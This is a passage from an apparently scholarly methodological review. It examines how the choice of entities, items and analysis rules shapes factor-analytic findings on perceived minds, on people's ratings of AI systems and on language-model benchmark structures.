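Malle matches affect to Weisman and colleagues' body dimension, moral and mental regulation to heart, and reality interaction to mind. The match is loosest for emotions, since joy groups with hunger in Malle's first study but mainly with pride in Weisman and colleagues' first. In Weisman and colleagues' fourth study, joy and happiness moved to the body factor, which is closer to Malle's results. That study and Malle's first both used a wide range of entities, so part of the disagreement about "heart" probably arose because Weisman and colleagues'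 first study used only a beetle and a robot.

### Why one component can explain 80% of the variance

Tzelios and colleagues argued in 2022 that perceived minds differ along only one dimension. They had psychology students rate 40 entities in three of their datasets and 43 in the last, on six or nine capacities. One component accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance in the average ratings. Rocks and chairs were at one end and human adults at the other.

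This result differs less from the 2007 study than it seems, since the largest component there accounted for 88% of the variance. The figures for individual ratings are much lower. The table gives the eigenvalue of the largest component or factor divided by the number of capacities.

| Study | Entities | Each row | Share of largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 13 | Average for a character | 88% |
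| Tzelios and colleagues | 40 to 43 | Average for an entity | 80–85% |
| Weisman and colleagues | 21 | One person's ratings | 57% |
| Weisman and colleagues | Beetle and robot | One person's ratings | 38% |

The last two rows use the same 40 capacities. Most of the increase from 38% to 57% probably comes from adding entities such as staplers and adults, which score low or high on nearly everything, because differences between groups of entities add to the correlations. (Weisman and colleagues' own figures are 46% and 63%, because they divide by the variance that all the factors explain.)

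Averaging ratings across people removes individual disagreements, which further raises the first component's share of the variance. Tzelios and colleagues asked some students to rate one entity at a time on every capacity, and others to rate every entity on one capacity at a time. Both orders gave one component. This suggests that whether respondents focus on entities or capacities matters little once their ratings are averaged, although the study used only six capacities and a longer list might still show an effect.

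The short list also makes a second dimension harder to detect. The six capacities in the last dataset of Tzelios and colleagues (hunger, fear, pleasure, memory, self-control and morality) are all in the 2007 list. Based on the loadings published in 2007, an analysis of just these six with the original 13 characters would give eigenvalues of about 4.57 and 1.23, or 76% and 21% of the variance. In the last dataset, the largest component has 80%, which leaves up to 20% for the next. So the two sets of ratings may be quite similar, even though one study reported two dimensions and the other one.

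The choice of rule for keeping components could explain the different counts. One of the nine rules that Tzelios and colleagues applied is the *broken-stick rule*, which keeps a component only if its share of the variance exceeds the share expected from breaking a stick at random into as many pieces as there are items. With six items, the second-longest piece averages 24% of the stick, so a second component with at most 20% of the variance could not pass. The rule would also have rejected the 2007 study's second component, which had 8% of the variance, because the threshold for 18 items is 14%.

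Parallel analysis would also have rejected the second component. In random tables with 13 rows and 18 columns, the second eigenvalue is about 3, and a real second component must exceed that to be kept. In the 2007 study, all the eigenvalues after the first summed to only 2.15, so no second component could have passed, however meaningful it was. Finding only one component by this rule is therefore poor evidence that there is only one dimension.

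Almost all of the other eight rules, which work differently, also favored one component. But every resample behind these results had the same entities and capacities, so the resampling measures only how much the number of components depends on who gave the ratings.

### Did the choice of entities make no difference?

Tzelios and colleagues also concluded that changing the entities made no substantive difference, but their only change to the entities was to add three humans, including an identity thief, to a set that already had 14 humans, 12 animals and 14 other entities. They replaced two capacities at the same time.

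An invented example shows how little this can reveal. Suppose the humans average 6.5 for hunger and 5 for self-control, the animals 6.5 and 3, and the remaining entities 1.5 for both. Within each group, the ratings of the two capacities are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 0.5.

| Entities in the study | Correlation between hunger and self-control |
|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.72 |
| All 40 and three more humans | 0.73 |
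| Only the 26 humans and animals | 0 |

Adding three humans hardly changes the correlation between ratings of hunger and self-control, but removing the rocks, chairs and other non-animals eliminates it. In this example, hunger separates living things from objects, and self-control mainly separates humans from everything else. The two ratings appear to measure the same thing only because objects score low on both.

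A 2021 study of animals alone did find more than one dimension. Megan Callahan and colleagues had people rate 36 nonhuman animals on 40 capacities and found one factor for emotional traits and another for cognitive ones. But they also asked about different capacities than Tzelios and colleagues did, so we can't conclude that leaving out objects was the cause. A direct test would be to reanalyze the existing data without the objects, then without the humans.

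### Other countries and other kinds of entity

Within the United States, the choice of respondents does not seem to explain the disagreement. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* cites evidence that online samples give very similar factors to more representative samples recruited in places such as the Department of Motor Vehicles. Comparisons between countries have given less consistent results.

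Willard and McNamara also interviewed 291 people in Fiji, some Indigenous iTaukei and some of Indian descent, about the same 18 capacities in "most people" and in God. The answers gave three factors for each, but the factors differed. For people, the experience capacities mostly stayed together, while agency split, with planning and thinking separate from moral awareness and understanding others' feelings. For God, the agency capacities stayed together and experience split, with material desires, fear and hunger forming one factor and embarrassment, anger and hope part of another.

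The respondents and capacities were almost the same in both analyses, but the entity and the questions both changed. The questions about God asked for a comparison with most people, so the different result may not be due to the entity alone. The third factor for people is also weak. It reflects mainly planning, which loads 0.70, while thinking loads 0.40 and self-control only 0.29.

An interviewer read the questions aloud in Fiji, as in the study of the Tsimane. Willard and McNamara interviewed 47 of the Canadian students the same way and found no significant difference in average ratings. However, interviews could change the correlations, and therefore the factors, without changing the averages.

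In 2021 Kara Weisman and colleagues published a larger comparison of 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. In every country, both adults and children separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations. Social and emotional abilities belonged with the body, with the mind or in a third factor, depending on the group.

Malle (2021), in *What the mind is*, suggested that some of this variation came from the items. The study's 23 capacities did not cover morality or understanding other people, and adults in Ghana and Vanuatu combined emotion with perception and cognition. Malle expects that adding moral and social items would provide a contrast that separates emotion from cognition.

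Adding moral items could separate emotion from cognition in Ghana, but it would not change the correlations among the existing items unless it also changed how people answered them. If feeling sad and remembering things correlate highly there, they will still do so in a longer questionnaire. The factors could separate if one of the two were more closely related to the moral items than the other. If both were related to the moral items in the same way, they would stay together, and the difference between countries would be harder to attribute to the questionnaire.

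### Two factors for a club and three for its members

Ratings of groups such as companies also test whether the dimensions depend on the entity being rated. Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, had 117 students in the Tokyo area rate an invented club, an invented company and the members of each on 22 capacities. Plots of the eigenvalues suggested two factors for the groups, experience and agency, and three for the members, including a separate factor for recognizing others' emotions and intentions and communicating with them.

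The researchers suggest that understanding others stands out more when people think about members of a group. Another possible cause is how the study presented the groups. Half the students read about a close-knit club and company, whose members often interacted, and the rest read about looser ones. The factor analyses combined the responses from both halves.

Students who read about the close-knit club rated the club higher on both agency and recognizing others than students who read the other version. They rated its members higher on recognizing others (3.82 against 3.07 on a five-point scale) but lower on agency (3.36 against 3.88). Combining the two groups therefore raises the correlation between agency and recognizing others for the club and lowers it for the members. If the two scores correlated at 0.5 within each group, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation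 of 0.73 for the club and 0.21 for its members in the combined data.

The extra factor could therefore come from the two descriptions, even if people organize the minds of groups and individuals in the same way. Analyzing each version separately would help settle this, but each analysis would include fewer than 60 students. The difference between groups and members also depends on the method, because confirmatory analyses favored three factors for both.

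### Which disagreements are failed replications

Weisman and colleagues replicated the experience and agency dimensions when they followed the original procedure. Those dimensions describe how characters differ in their average ratings, while Weisman and colleagues' own three dimensions, body, heart and mind, describe which capacities people tend to attribute together. They suggest that people may need both frameworks, one for sorting different beings and the other for making sense of a single mind.

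The one-dimension and two-dimension studies disagree about the same question, since both analyzed average ratings of entities. A single dimension is a good summary for ranking everything from rocks to adults, but a poor one for predicting which characters people would punish and which they would protect, as the 2007 study did. Tzelios and colleagues used few capacities and very varied entities, so their results do not show that the second dimension is absent.

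Body, heart and mind have replicated less consistently. Malle's studies support three dimensions in the United States but place some emotions differently. The results from Ghana and Vanuatu are closer to a failed replication, because people there answered the same questions as the American respondents but their answers did not form the same three factors. The broader division between bodily sensations and cognition did hold up in all five countries. In Fiji, experience and agency may have failed to replicate as two undivided factors, but the loadings are too weak to be sure.

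Changing the question can also change the dimensions without contradicting earlier results. Malle's respondents gave different patterns of answers when asked what a robot should have rather than what it has. *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people in six countries shared a two-dimensional view of how minds *develop*, in which perceptual abilities emerge early and reflective and evaluative ones later. Those two dimensions do not replicate experience and agency, and Malle's five do not refute them.

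## How ratings of AI minds depend on the machines and questions chosen

Gray and colleagues wrote their questions for rating people, animals, God and a single robot. Researchers now ask people the same questions about chatbots, robots and self-driving cars, often without including any people or animals for comparison.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) covered more machines than most studies. In it, 975 US adults rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, with each person seeing 13 of the 26. Two questions measured agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and two measured experience (feeling pain and pleasure), all on a scale from 0 to 100.

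| Entities | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 4 (rock) to 94 (adult human) | 4 (plate) to 97 (adult human) |
| 14 AI systems | 22 (Jennie) to 39 (Cicero) | 5 (Roomba) to 17 (Jennie) |

The AI systems' ratings covered about a fifth of the full range on agency and an eighth on experience. The systems included Jennie, a robot puppy; Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy; and Roomba, a vacuum cleaner. Cicero was rated about level with a chicken on agency. On experience, ChatGPT did not differ significantly from a rock, and even Jennie was rated far below an ant.

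Most of the variation in experience comes from three machines. Jennie scored highest, followed by Replika, a companion chatbot, and Sophia, a humanoid robot. Among the other 11 systems, only three comparisons were statistically significant, and all three involved Roomba. A study without Jennie, Replika and Sophia would therefore have found that machines differ almost only in agency.

Jennie also had the lowest agency score of the 14 machines, which lowers the correlation between the two scores within that group. Humans and rocks raise the correlation across all 26 entities.

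The narrow range makes moral judgments harder to predict too. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserves, and averaged the answers into a score for *moral patiency*. Agency and experience explained 18% of the variance in this score among the AI systems. Across all 26 entities, a model that also included whether the entity was an AI explained 48%. In that model, ten more points of experience went with 5.2 more points of moral patiency for AI systems and 4.3 for the other entities. Since the relationship was no weaker for AI systems, their narrow range probably explains much of the difference between 18% and 48%.

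### When almost everyone gives the lowest rating

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked only about large language models. Their 470 participants, US adults with little knowledge of AI, rated the models on 40 capacities from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). About three quarters had first watched a short video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions.

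A factor analysis gave three factors, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. Their average ratings were 4.60, 1.75 and 1.12. The physiological rating was almost the lowest possible, a *floor effect*, and the companion video hardly changed it (1.14, against 1.12 for everyone else). But the video raised cognitive ratings from 4.47 to 5.00 and emotional ratings from 1.62 to 2.15.

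When almost everyone gives an item the lowest rating, the item has little variance. A correlation matrix rescales every item to a variance of 1, so a few unusual answers can determine that item's correlations. Suppose 96% of people rate a chatbot's capacity for hunger at 1 and the other 4% rate it at 4, for an average of 1.12. If everyone rates tiredness the same as hunger, the two items correlate at 1. If half of the 4% rate tiredness at 1 instead, the correlation falls to 0.70. In a sample of 470, that half is about nine people, and some of them might be joking or not paying attention.

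The physiological factor explained 4.8% of the variance, compared with 26.4% for the largest factor. This smaller factor may reflect a real distinction between bodies and minds, since people have little reason to think that a language model gets hungry. But items can also group together because nearly everyone gives them the lowest rating, as may have happened with Saucier's factor of insults. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from ratings of language models alone. If people also rated an animal, their answers about hunger would vary more, but the factors would then partly describe how animals differ from language models.

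The researchers also changed the balance of the items. They started from Weisman and colleagues' 40 capacities and tested a longer list on eight people, whose comments suggested it had too many items on sensing and feeling. They then removed six, including pain, nausea and detecting odors, and added six, including intelligence, knowing things and paying attention. These changes probably made the physiological factor smaller and the cognitive factor larger. A follow-up with 604 people kept only ten capacities, five cognitive and five emotional, so it could not have found a physiological factor.

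Unexpectedly, "having thoughts", "having intentions" and "holding beliefs" belonged to the emotional factor, while reasoning and remembering belonged to the cognitive one. In the 2007 study, thinking and remembering were both part of agency. People may be willing to say that a chatbot reasons, in the sense that it produces reasoned answers, but not that it has thoughts. A predefined agency score would have hidden this distinction by averaging these capacities together.

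### Factor counts that researchers expected or imposed

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states. They had chosen ten to represent intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten to represent experience, such as happiness and guilt. A principal component analysis gave two main components, which matched these groups and explained 45% and 19% of the variance.

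This is a useful check that the questions worked as planned, but it is weak evidence that people see exactly two dimensions in ChatGPT. The list did not include hunger, pain or tiredness, so a separate factor for the body could not appear. Chen and colleagues included bodily items and found three factors in ratings of similar systems. They also used a different method to choose the number of factors, so the items may not be the only reason the results differ.

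In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants read about a robot named George, whose caretaker either maintained him or stabbed his sensors with a scalpel. The first experiment, with 429 people, gave three components: experience, agency, and a third for morality and understanding emotions. The researchers set this result aside and reran the analysis with the number of components fixed at two, which left 13 items on experience and five on agency. A second experiment, with 677 people, gave two components with the same items.

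The second experiment supports the two-component solution, but both experiments also varied whether George could detect and show emotions. In the first, among people who read that nobody harmed him, describing George as emotional raised his average experience rating from 1.90 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale, but his agency rating only from 4.09 to 4.37. Combining responses to the two descriptions therefore strengthens the correlations among the experience items and has little effect on those among the agency items. The emotional description also moved experience ratings away from the bottom of the scale, where they had less room to vary. In the second experiment, again without harm, the standard deviation of the experience score was 0.75 for the unemotional robot and 1.47 for the emotional one, nearly four times the variance. An experience factor is easier to find when some participants read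 about a robot with emotions.

Descriptions had an even larger effect in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, an invented AI assistant. Some descriptions presented Corion as autonomous (setting its own goals and acting independently), and some as sentient (able to sense and feel). Participants then rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind in general, each on a six-item scale.

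Exploratory factor analyses gave three dimensions and separated sentience from autonomy. In the second experiment, where the descriptions differed only in sentience, perceived autonomy and perceived sentience still correlated at 0.78. Reading that Corion was sentient raised its average sentience rating from 6 to 69 out of 100 and its autonomy rating by about 37 points. Based on the published averages and spreads, this difference between the two groups of readers would produce a correlation of about 0.52 even if the two ratings were unrelated within each group. To reach 0.78 overall, the correlation within each group must have been about 0.59.

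The last two experiments varied autonomy and sentience independently, which removes most of the correlation that comes from the descriptions. Across all four experiments, the lowest correlation between any two scales was 0.16, and it involved autonomy. In these data, how closely people connect autonomy with sentience depends heavily on which versions of Corion they read about.

A correlation of 0.78 does not rule out separate factors, because even closely related abilities, like vocabulary and grammar in the earlier example, can split into two factors when there are enough items on each. If items on the same scale correlate at 0.9 and items on different scales at 0.7, two scales of six items correlate at 0.76, yet the second eigenvalue is 1.3 and the Kaiser rule keeps two factors. With two items per scale, the second eigenvalue is only 0.5 and the rule keeps only one. With six items on autonomy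 and six on sentience, the two had a good chance of appearing as separate factors. Pauketat and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier three-dimensional findings, but the items were different, so finding three dimensions again does not mean that they are the same three.

### One chatbot, two verdicts

Many studies skip factor analysis and average the items into scores chosen beforehand. Which items go into the average can then decide the conclusion, as these invented ratings on a seven-point scale illustrate:

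| Capacity | Chatbot | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 6 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 2 |
| Communicating | 6 | 3 |
| Pain | 1 | 7 |
| Hunger | 1 | 7 |
| Joy | 2 | 6 |

Suppose one researcher asks people to rate a chatbot and a dog on remembering, reasoning, communicating and feeling pain. The chatbot averages 4.5 and the dog 4.0, so people seem to see more mind in the chatbot. Another researcher asks about remembering, pain, hunger and joy, and the chatbot averages 2.5 and the dog 6.0. People's views of the chatbot and the dog are the same in both studies, but replacing two of the four questions reversed the ranking.

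Real ratings of the robot George show the same effect. His overall mind score is the average of 18 items, 13 of them on experience. In the first experiment, which involved no harm, the emotional version scored 3.82 and the unemotional one 2.51, a gap of 1.31. If agency and experience had counted equally, the gap would have been 1.00.

Reporting agency and experience separately solves that problem, but a similar one remains because each score depends on the items used to measure it. Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence, based on items such as memory, communication and knowing. Ladak and colleagues measured agency by planning and self-control, and ChatGPT scored between 22 and 39. A reader who treats both as measures of agency could conclude that people rate ChatGPT above the middle of the scale or well below it, depending on the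 study. Other differences may contribute, since Ladak and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT alongside other entities, often including animals and people, while Colombatto and colleagues' participants rated only ChatGPT.

Averages can also hide how the answers are distributed. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not") to 100 ("clearly has"). The mean was 21.5, but the median was 6 and 43% of participants chose 1. One could truthfully report that most people see some possibility of consciousness in ChatGPT, or that most put it very close to the bottom of the scale.

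### How a scale gets passed on

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, show how the choice of dimensions carries over into later work. They cite the three-factor results of Malle and of Weisman and colleagues, but use experience and agency as their "foundational model". Their 46 participants rated AI in general on these two dimensions, chatted for 15 minutes with a Replika companion called Jackie, and then judged its potential as a companion. Before the chat, they rated AI an average of 4.24 out of 7 on agency and 2.31 on experience.

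People who saw more agency in AI tended to expect more inspiration and personal growth from Jackie, while those who saw more experience in AI tended to expect more of a bond. Banks and Li suggest that there are two pathways from perceived mind to companionship, but they could hardly have found a third because they used only two scores for mind. A study using Malle's dimensions could have tested whether moral capacities matter separately from memory and communication.

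The evidence for two distinct pathways is also weak. The two kinds of companionship correlated at 0.78, and the regressions used only 38 people. In the regression for experience, the coefficient was 0.43 for bonding (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.72) and 0.16 for personal growth (−0.09 to 0.41). The intervals overlap considerably, so the data do not clearly show that experience is more closely tied to bonding than to growth.

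Borrowing an established scale was reasonable, because a sample of 46 is far too small to derive new dimensions. But it is a problem if later researchers count such studies as further evidence for two dimensions, since reliable scores like Banks and Li's do not show that two are enough.

### The case for keeping the same questions

Researchers need to reuse survey items to tell whether opinions about machines have changed or only the questions have. Colombatto and colleagues repeated a consciousness question from a survey 13 months earlier and found that the share of people who saw no consciousness at all in ChatGPT had risen from 33% to 43%, although the new study had added another task, which complicates the comparison. Ladak and colleagues could likewise compare their results for current chatbots with 2007 results for Kismet, a sociable robot. In both cases, people rated the machines very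 low on experience and higher on agency.

Agency and experience also help predict how people treat machines. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants about the populations of countries, then offered them advice supposedly from ChatGPT. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took the advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it took it slightly less often. A single score for mind would have combined these opposite relationships. In Ladak and colleagues' data on AI systems, experience had more than twice the effect of agency on moral patiency (0.43 versus 0.20 points for each one-point increase).

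But the moral predictions do not fully carry over to machines. The theory that grew out of the 2007 study links agency to *moral agency*, the capacity to do right or wrong, and experience to moral patiency. For the AI systems, experience predicted moral agency about as well as agency did (0.26 against 0.28). Cicero was rated highest of the 14 in agency, but in moral agency it ranked above only Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero. A Tesla self-driving car was rated highest in moral agency, about level with a chimpanzee, perhaps because it can kill someone, unlike a board-game program.

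Researchers can also predict moral judgments without knowing the right number of dimensions. Pain and pleasure may predict moral concern whether they belong to a broad experience factor or a narrower bodily one. Researchers can keep the old items for comparison, add capacities on which machines plausibly differ, and publish the average rating for every item so that others can regroup the items later.

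## Testing whether a factor structure survives new stimuli

Item-level results alone don't show whether the same factors would reappear with different items or entities. Testing this takes six steps, most of which need no new data.

| Step | What it can detect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the populations of items and entities | Parts of the domain that the study leaves out | A decision about where the domain ends, which critics can dispute |
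| Sample from both populations | Results that depend on hand-picked stimuli | Running new tests or collecting new ratings |
| Refit on random subsets of items | Factors that rest on a few items | Computing time, and weaker evidence for narrow factors |
| Leave out whole model families | Factors that come from one group of related models | Fewer entities in each analysis |
| Compare the loadings | Factors that keep their name but change their content | Little, apart from a check against chance |
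| Predict items left out of the analysis | Factors that fit the original table but don't extend beyond it | Enough entities with scores on every item |

### Drawing the sample

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that language models have separate mathematical and verbal abilities. The researcher could draw the items from a public catalog of text-based tests, and the models from a list of base models released in a given period. Both lists will have gaps, but other people can inspect them.

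Simple random sampling works badly for narrow abilities. If 5% of the tests in the catalog measure spatial reasoning, a random draw of 20 tests includes two or more of them only 26% of the time, and a single test can't form its own factor. Drawing 40 tests raises this to 60%. Sorting the catalog by subject and drawing at least two tests from each is more efficient.

Collecting new data is the main expense in testing a factor structure on new stimuli. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, and even this fairly small set of models and tasks produced 366,606 records. Testing fewer models saves money but can make the results less reliable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. It found that the estimation methods fast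 enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings when there were few models, or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed.

### Refitting on random sets of questions

Random subsets of a battery can lose a real factor because too few of its items remain. If a factor rests on four of 44 benchmarks, a random half of the battery contains fewer than two of them 30% of the time. Drawing items separately from each part of the battery avoids this.

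Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested whether a factor structure holds across different samples of questions. They used 4,287 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Kearns also used. The leaderboard's six benchmarks contain 20,743 questions. They drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted six competing structures to the sample, and repeated this 400 times.

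In a *hierarchical* structure, each benchmark has its own factor, and a general factor affects the questions only through those benchmark factors. In a *bifactor* structure, every question loads directly on both a general factor and a factor for its own benchmark, and none of the factors correlate.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the structures. If a structure fits just as well after shuffling, the benchmarks' grouping of questions is no evidence for it. In the table, the usual minimum for fit is again 0.95. Accuracy is for predicting held-out answers, and guessing would give 0.5.

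| Structure | Fit, real benchmarks | Fit, shuffled | Accuracy, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits best, but mostly because it is flexible. It beats the single general factor by 0.126 with the real benchmarks and by 0.109 after shuffling. The ordinary bifactor structure's advantage falls from 0.083 to 0.037, so a little over half of it depends on the real benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor structure because it balances fit, accuracy and simplicity.

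The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The researchers use them to detect overfitting, but the model with six correlated factors has only nine more parameters than the hierarchical one. With data from thousands of AI models, nine extra parameters should not reduce accuracy from 0.94 to 0.73, so part of the drop may come from how the software estimated the factor scores.

A strong general factor appeared consistently across the draws, with a median reliability of 0.85 in the bifactor structure. The factors for instruction following and mathematics reached 0.68 and 0.62, but those for the other four benchmarks were all below 0.30, so there is little evidence that the questions in those four share much beyond the general factor. All six structures also underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks are related, which suggests that something else links them, such as a shared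 answer format.

Hardy and colleagues call the general factor real and stable, but their evidence supports stability only across questions from these six benchmarks, because every draw used the same benchmarks and models. Scores on the factor also rise steadily with parameter count, so the factor could partly reflect the mix of small and large models in the table. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor analyses of human data tend to exaggerate general factors, and that nobody has checked whether the same is true for language models.

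Model rankings can change even when the factor is stable. When the researchers ranked models by the general factor, adjusting for contributor and model type, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%.

### Which models to leave out together

A factor can come from the choice of models, and drawing new questions won't reveal this. Researchers can check for it by leaving out one model family at a time and refitting the factors. Removing models at random is a weaker test because closely related models usually stay in the data. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of their 60 models, which came from 24 families, and each factor rotated by less than 14 degrees. Removing whole families might have changed the factors more.

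Two studies found results that depended on a few model families. One of Contreras's five questionnaire factors changed considerably when OpenAI's models were left out. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages with translated ones, left out each of 17 families in turn. Four relationships between native and translated tests held every time, but two others depended on which models were included.

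It isn't obvious what should count as a family, though. Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory to divide the variance in leaderboard scores among several sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark (some are harder than others) | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type, such as chat model or merged model | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these, and unexplained variance | 42.2% |

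"Contributor" means the account that submitted a model, together with whether the model and its base model were still available. Differences in benchmark difficulty account for 43.1% of the variance, but a harder benchmark lowers every model's score, so difficulty alone doesn't affect a ranking. Contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance. Their share of the total variance was still 7.8% after the researchers adjusted for model size, and it exceeded architecture's share however finely they divided the groups.

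A test that leaves out one architecture at a time can miss similarities between models from the same contributor, who may have trained several architectures on the same data. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor figure as a causal effect, because it also reflects differences in computing power, tuning and documentation. The figure is still a reason to run the test twice, once leaving out each architecture in turn and once leaving out each contributor.

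Treating families as units makes the results less precise. Hou and colleagues had 54 models from 23 families. If all 54 were independent, a correlation of 0.5 between two tasks would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.68. If models in the same family were identical, there would be only 23 independent results, and the interval would run from 0.11 to 0.76. The correct width is somewhere between the two. To allow for similarity within families, the researchers resampled whole families instead of single models when estimating the uncertainty of their factors.

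Leaving out a model family can't reveal an influence that all families share. If every developer trains models for the same popular benchmarks, the resulting correlations will remain when any one developer's models are removed. The same limitation applies to studies of perceived minds, where the closest equivalent of a model family is a kind of entity, such as animals or objects.

### How similar loadings can mislead

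After a refit, the researcher has to decide whether the new factors match the old ones. The usual measure is the congruence coefficient, also known as Tucker's φ. If a factor has loadings $a$ in one solution and $b$ in the other,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum ab}{\sqrt{\sum a^2 \sum b^2}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 when the loadings are proportional. A common rule of thumb is that 0.85 indicates fair similarity, a more lenient threshold than the 0.90 used in the Tsimane study.

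Suppose three items load 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on a factor, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 after the refit. The item that best represented the factor now represents it worst, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of loadings is −1. Yet φ still passes the threshold for fair similarity. The products of the paired loadings add up to 0.32 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.00, and the squared loadings add up to 1.16 in each solution, so φ is 1.00/1.16 = 0.86.

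The coefficient is high because it compares loadings with zero, whereas a correlation compares them with their mean. Any two sets of positive loadings therefore look somewhat alike. If the items in one set are put in random order, φ averages

$$\frac{n\,\bar a\,\bar b}{\sqrt{\sum a^2 \sum b^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean loadings. In this example the average is 0.93, and 0.86 is the lowest value that any order can give.

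The problem is worst for general factors, on which all items have similar positive loadings. Five loadings spread evenly from 0.8 to 1 have an average φ of 0.994 with the same loadings in random order. This is the same value calculated earlier for Krakauer's general component before and after its largest rotation. It shows that the benchmarks still rose and fell together, but it is weak evidence that their relative importance stayed the same.

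In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found that chance agreement matters in practice. They asked 37 language models to answer four questionnaires as 100 real Lithuanian employees, giving the models each person's age, role and similar details. They compared the factors in each model's answers with those in 263 employees' answers. To see how much congruence to expect by chance, they shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ.

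| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The seven models that did not exceed chance on work performance had no usable factor solution, so every model that could be compared did exceed chance. Two models also lacked a solution on each of the questionnaires about change. On work engagement, the average φ was higher, but ten models' answers matched the employees' factors no better than chance. One of these models, Nemotron 3 Super, had a φ of 0.856, which is above the usual threshold for fair similarity.

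A higher φ than the shuffled data give is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that the items match better than chance, which is far from showing that the factors are the same. The φ between two random halves of the original respondents is a useful upper reference, since sampling error alone keeps it below 1. If researchers rotated the real solutions to match the original as closely as possible, they should do the same with the shuffled ones, because the rotation itself raises φ.

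The comparison should also allow the number of factors to change. When Maimon and colleagues refitted their eight-factor solution with six or seven factors, some of the original eight merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight stayed within 26 degrees of their earlier positions. These refits show the effect of choosing a different number, but a test with new benchmarks should apply the retention rule again and report how many factors it retains.

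### Predicting benchmarks the factors have not seen

Another way to test factors is to see whether they help predict scores on an item left out of the analysis. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu did this for four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling bank customers' requests. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026.

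The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The economic benchmarks therefore did not form a factor of their own.

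Zhu tested how much of the general factor reflects release date. A single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three. The largest accounted for 74.5% of the common variance before adjustment for release date and 59.6% after. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the preset threshold of 15, so Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

The 95% confidence interval, which runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, matters more than the near miss. The data are compatible with no drop and with a drop twice the threshold. The threshold also has a weak basis, since Zhu acknowledges setting it after misreading the results of Kearns's control for scale.

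To test prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark, estimated three factors from the other eleven using four fifths of the configurations, and predicted the remaining fifth's scores on the hidden benchmark. Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction, and compared the three factors with a single index, the plain average of the other eleven scores.

Ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of its coefficients, predicted 77.1% of the variance in the economic benchmarks from the average and 80.8% from the three factors. The three factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055). The reduction was almost the same with one row per base model, and a second linear method gave a similar result. Two, four or five factors also predicted better than the average, and three factors predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did.

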